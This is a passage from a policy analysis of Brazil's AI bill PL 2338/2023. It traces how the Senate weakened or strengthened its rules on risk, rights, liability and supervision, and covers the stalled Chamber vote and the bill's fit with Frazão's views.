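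Santos quotes her as saying that the duty is fluid because the law can't foresee everything managers will need to do, especially in business, which involves taking risks. He cites her chapter for the view that directors must make a proper effort but don't guarantee success. He also relies on it to argue that directors should obtain the information and audits they need to check that AI software is safe, as far as technically and practically possible.

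This liability is separate from the company's liability under the bill. The accountant would claim compensation from the employer or the software supplier, and he wouldn't need to prove fault. If he won, the employer might try to recover its loss from a director who had bought the software without asking whether anyone had tested it for bias. A director who had read the tests and acted on the warnings would have a good defence, even if the software still discriminated.

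## How much of that approach has survived in Congress?

The Senate kept PL 2338/2023's main structure of banned uses, high-risk uses and rights for affected people, but loosened many of its rules. The Chamber of Deputies received the bill on 17 March 2025, and there was no sign that it had voted by early December 2026.

### The Senate's vote

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, presented several rewritten versions between June and December 2024. The temporary committee on AI approved the last one on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Only four senators appear in the log published by Senado Federal as voting against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Three parties withdrew their requests for separate votes on individual amendments.

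Most of the bargaining had taken place in committee, where Gomes accepted dozens of amendments at least in part. Senators proposed another 45 for the debate in the full Senate. Of these, 14 were withdrawn by their author, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31.

Gomes set out the substitute text in almost final form in his report of 3 December 2024, *Complementação de Voto*. The log records two later changes. The committee accepted Amendment 157, on online content, and the full Senate adjusted the wording of Article 44, on a public database of high-risk AI. The table uses the article numbers from the 3 December version.

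| Subject | 2023 bill | Senate text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Basic duties for all systems and more for high-risk ones (Arts. 19–20) | A general duty to ensure safety and respect rights (Art. 17); detailed duties for high-risk systems, limited to "reasonable efforts" (Art. 18) | Weakened |
| Preliminary assessment | Mandatory for every system (Art. 13) | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI (Arts. 12 and 29) | Weakened |
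| Prohibited uses | Harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring by the state (Art. 14); strict limits on police facial recognition (Art. 15) | Adds autonomous weapons, profiling to predict crime, and child sexual abuse material; gives police more exceptions for facial recognition (Art. 13) | Strengthened, except on facial recognition |
| High-risk list | 14 purposes, including credit rating (Art. 17) | 12 purposes, without a credit rating entry (Art. 14) | Weakened |
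| Rights of affected persons | Explanation, challenge and human review, not confined to high-risk systems (Arts. 5–12) | The same three rights, for high-risk systems only (Arts. 5–8) | Weakened |
| Impact assessment | Mandatory for high-risk systems, with detailed rules on who does it and how (Arts. 22–26) | Still mandatory for high-risk systems, with fewer fixed requirements (Arts. 25–28) | Weakened |
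| Liability | No need to prove fault for high-risk or prohibited systems (Art. 27) | Existing consumer and civil law, with help for victims on proof (Arts. 35–37) | Special no-fault rule removed |
| Supervision | Government to designate an authority later (Art. 32) | Names the data protection authority, the ANPD, as coordinator of the sectoral regulators (Arts. 45–48) | Strengthened |

The longer list of bans is less strict than it looks. Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the armed forces' own systems. The text also bans AI that uses someone's personality or past behaviour to assess their risk of offending, but Article 14 lists some profiling by administrative authorities to predict offences as only high risk. A court or regulator would have to decide which uses are banned and which are high risk.

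### Companies no longer have to classify every system

Article 12 of the Senate text makes the risk assessment before release optional. A voluntary assessment counts as good practice and can work in the company's favour when authorities decide on penalties.

A company that skips the assessment still has to follow the high-risk rules if they apply to its system. But regulators lose a routine record of how companies classified their products. They can demand an assessment, though they first need to know which system to ask about. Developers of general-purpose AI and of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, must still do the assessment.

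Gomes explained that he had considerably relaxed the rules on both kinds of assessment out of respect for economic freedom. He considered some requirements of the impact assessment excessive and credited their removal to amendments by Senators Marcos Pontes, Laércio Oliveira, Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus and Marcos Rogério. The new articles no longer require assessors to be functionally independent. Sectoral regulators can also relax the assessment in cases they define.

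He did resist some further cuts. Several late amendments would have loosened the assessments again, and he rejected most of them.

### Credit and the right to an explanation

The refused loan applicant loses more under the Senate text than the rejected accountant, because credit rating is no longer on the high-risk list and the rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review now apply only to high-risk systems. The applicant could argue that credit falls under essential private services, which are still listed, or a regulator could add credit rating later. Otherwise she would have to rely on the LGPD's narrower right of review.

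Hiring stays on the list, so the accountant can still ask why the software rejected him and challenge the result. But the employer must now reply within a "reasonable" time instead of 15 days, and the ANPD will set deadlines and procedures that take the company's size into account. Article 8 also excuses companies from human oversight when it would take disproportionate effort, though they must then put other effective measures in place. The 2023 bill excused human review only if the company proved it impossible.

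Gomes says he partly accepted amendments by Pontes, Rogério and Oliveira to the article on these rights and to the scope of the law. He doesn't say which of the three, if any, asked to limit the rights to high-risk systems. He rejected proposals from Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, both of the Workers' Party, to guarantee human review of automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers.

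### Liability returns to the general law

The accountant would not have had to prove that anyone was at fault under the 2023 bill. Under the Senate text, his claim would fall under the Civil Code, which usually requires fault but allows liability without it for activities that are risky by nature. Courts must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk when they decide which rule applies (Article 36), so he might still win without proving fault, but this would no longer be certain.

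Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the system works would make proof excessively difficult. A rejected applicant who has never seen the software has a good case on both grounds. This is better than the preference for fault in PL 21/2020, though weaker than the jurists' rule. Gomes's report of 3 December does not discuss any amendment on liability, so it does not show who wanted the change.

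### The dispute over online platforms

One of the last disputes was over a provision that an intermediate draft had added to the 2023 bill, classifying AI used by internet applications as high risk. Rogério, Jesus and Lucas proposed removing it, and Gomes agreed, saying that the wording was too general and that the law must never be used against freedom of expression.

He kept risks to democracy and the integrity of information among the criteria for adding high-risk uses later. But Amendment 157, also by Rogério, leaves rules on online content that may affect free expression to separate legislation, including rules on AI that moderates or recommends posts. Gomes rejected the amendment on 3 December and accepted it two days later. It would probably stop a regulator from using the retained criteria to classify a social network's recommendation system as high-risk.

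These records show which senators asked for changes, but not which companies or groups persuaded them. On 4 September 2024, the committee held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice. According to the log, the five speakers included Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body in Washington, and a lawyer representing Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. Article 41 of Gomes's December text lets companies form self-regulatory associations, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the provision came from the hearing.

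### The bill in the Chamber

A special committee of the Chamber took up the bill in May 2025 and held public hearings that year. Luisa Canziani, who had written the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020, chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, was its rapporteur.

In early June 2026 a vote seemed close. Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI among the main subjects before Congress that week. Two days later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, Motta's reasons were that Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies needed to talk to the Senate first.

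Because Pacheco filed the jurists' draft as a new Senate bill, the senators have the final say. The Chamber therefore has good reason to seek a deal with them before it votes, even if this takes longer.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. The news site said this left companies in a regulatory vacuum, although they still had to meet the electoral court's strict AI rules for the campaign. In 2024, Frazão had already rejected the idea of a legal vacuum.

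Ribeiro has to deal with competing ideas from 37 attached proposals, which Senado Notícias counted in October. His public appearances offer only hints of how far he will change the Senate text. In June he defended a "living law", according to the headline of PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende 'Lei Viva' para IA* (2026). This could mean a law whose risk list regulators keep up to date, or one with fewer fixed duties.

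Ribeiro was still speaking about AI law on 3 December, on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026) reports that he presented Brazil as a model for other countries. There was no sign by then that he had published his version of the bill. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* reports that the Chamber finished voting on a digital markets bill, but that bill concerns competition and is separate from PL 2338/2023.

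### How the Senate text compares with Frazão's views

Frazão wanted a binding law with specific duties for companies, and the Senate chose this approach over that of PL 21/2020. Its bill would require developers and users of high-risk AI to keep documentation, test their systems and act against discriminatory bias. The optional risk assessment and the "reasonable efforts" standard bring back some of the flexibility she objected to in the earlier bills, but a regulator could still enforce the remaining duties.

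The Senate text keeps the graded approach to risk and the updatable list of risky uses that Frazão favours. Articles 15 and 16 let regulators add high-risk uses after a process that includes public participation and an analysis of the rule's likely impact. That process also fits her view that risk isn't a question for science alone.

Public participation is weaker in other parts of the bill. The articles on public bodies no longer require them to hold a consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system. Regulators decide when the public must take part in companies' impact assessments.

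The Senate text lists precaution among its principles but drops the 2023 bill's requirement to consider even speculative evidence of irreversible harm. This leaves the kind of general statement that Frazão criticised in the earlier bills.

Of the areas where Frazão was concerned about opaque judgements of people, admissions and hiring remain on the high-risk list, while health plans would still be covered only if they qualify as an essential service. The text departs most clearly from her concerns by dropping credit from the list. It also doesn't add investment or pricing decisions.

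On liability, the Senate may have moved towards Frazão's position. She had worried about joint liability for small shops. The Senate text creates no joint liability rule of its own, though the consumer code could still make them jointly liable.

The Senate text fills the enforcement gap she had noted by naming the ANPD as the authority, with full powers in sectors that have no regulator of their own. But the ANPD also enforces the LGPD, which she gave as an example of a poorly enforced law, and naming the agency in the bill doesn't make it more effective.

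The bill therefore matches Frazão's approach most closely in its overall design, and less closely in several duties that would put that design into effect. The match doesn't show that she was responsible for the design, because it came from a draft by 18 jurists. When Gomes explains his December changes, he cites senators' amendments and, on the integrity of information, the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20, but not Frazão.

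In an October 2024 interview, Frazão said the bill already prohibited autonomous weapons, so the ban in the December text is not evidence that she had asked for it. Because the interview predates the Senate vote, it also doesn't show what she thinks of the final compromise or the Chamber's delay.

### Would the bill slow AI development?

Frazão went further in the headline of her JOTA column of 17 September 2026, calling it urgent to slow AI's advances. She does not say in the headline or subtitle who should slow down, or whether she wants this done through PL 2338/2023.

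The Senate text would do little to slow the development of more capable models, if that is what she means. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although tests in real conditions must follow the law. Other laws, including the LGPD and copyright law, still apply. The bill does not pause training, require developers to hold a licence or limit computing power.

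It could delay some commercial releases. Article 30 covers general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk", which the bill defines as possible harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights. Before selling such a system, the developer must:

- describe the model and document its tests;
- record any risks it could not mitigate;
- follow the rules on personal data and copyright;
- publish a summary of the training data;
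- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources;
- provide clear technical instructions for other companies.

Article 31 also requires developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and reliable information before commercial release.

These duties take time and money, especially for a developer that hasn't kept good records. But Article 30 requires the developer to document the remaining risks without setting a level of risk that should stop a release. Article 33 also lets the authority simplify or waive the duties, depending on the risk and the state of the technology. Gomes rejected amendments that would have limited the duties to systems already classified as high risk.

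Article 13 treats prohibited uses differently, because it bans developing those systems as well as using them. That would stop particular products, such as autonomous weapons outside national defence, without slowing general progress in AI.

A slowdown across the leading AI companies would need cooperation from the countries where they operate. Two weeks after Frazão's column, Senado Notícias reported that the presidents of the United States and China had ruled out AI regulation at their meeting in late September.
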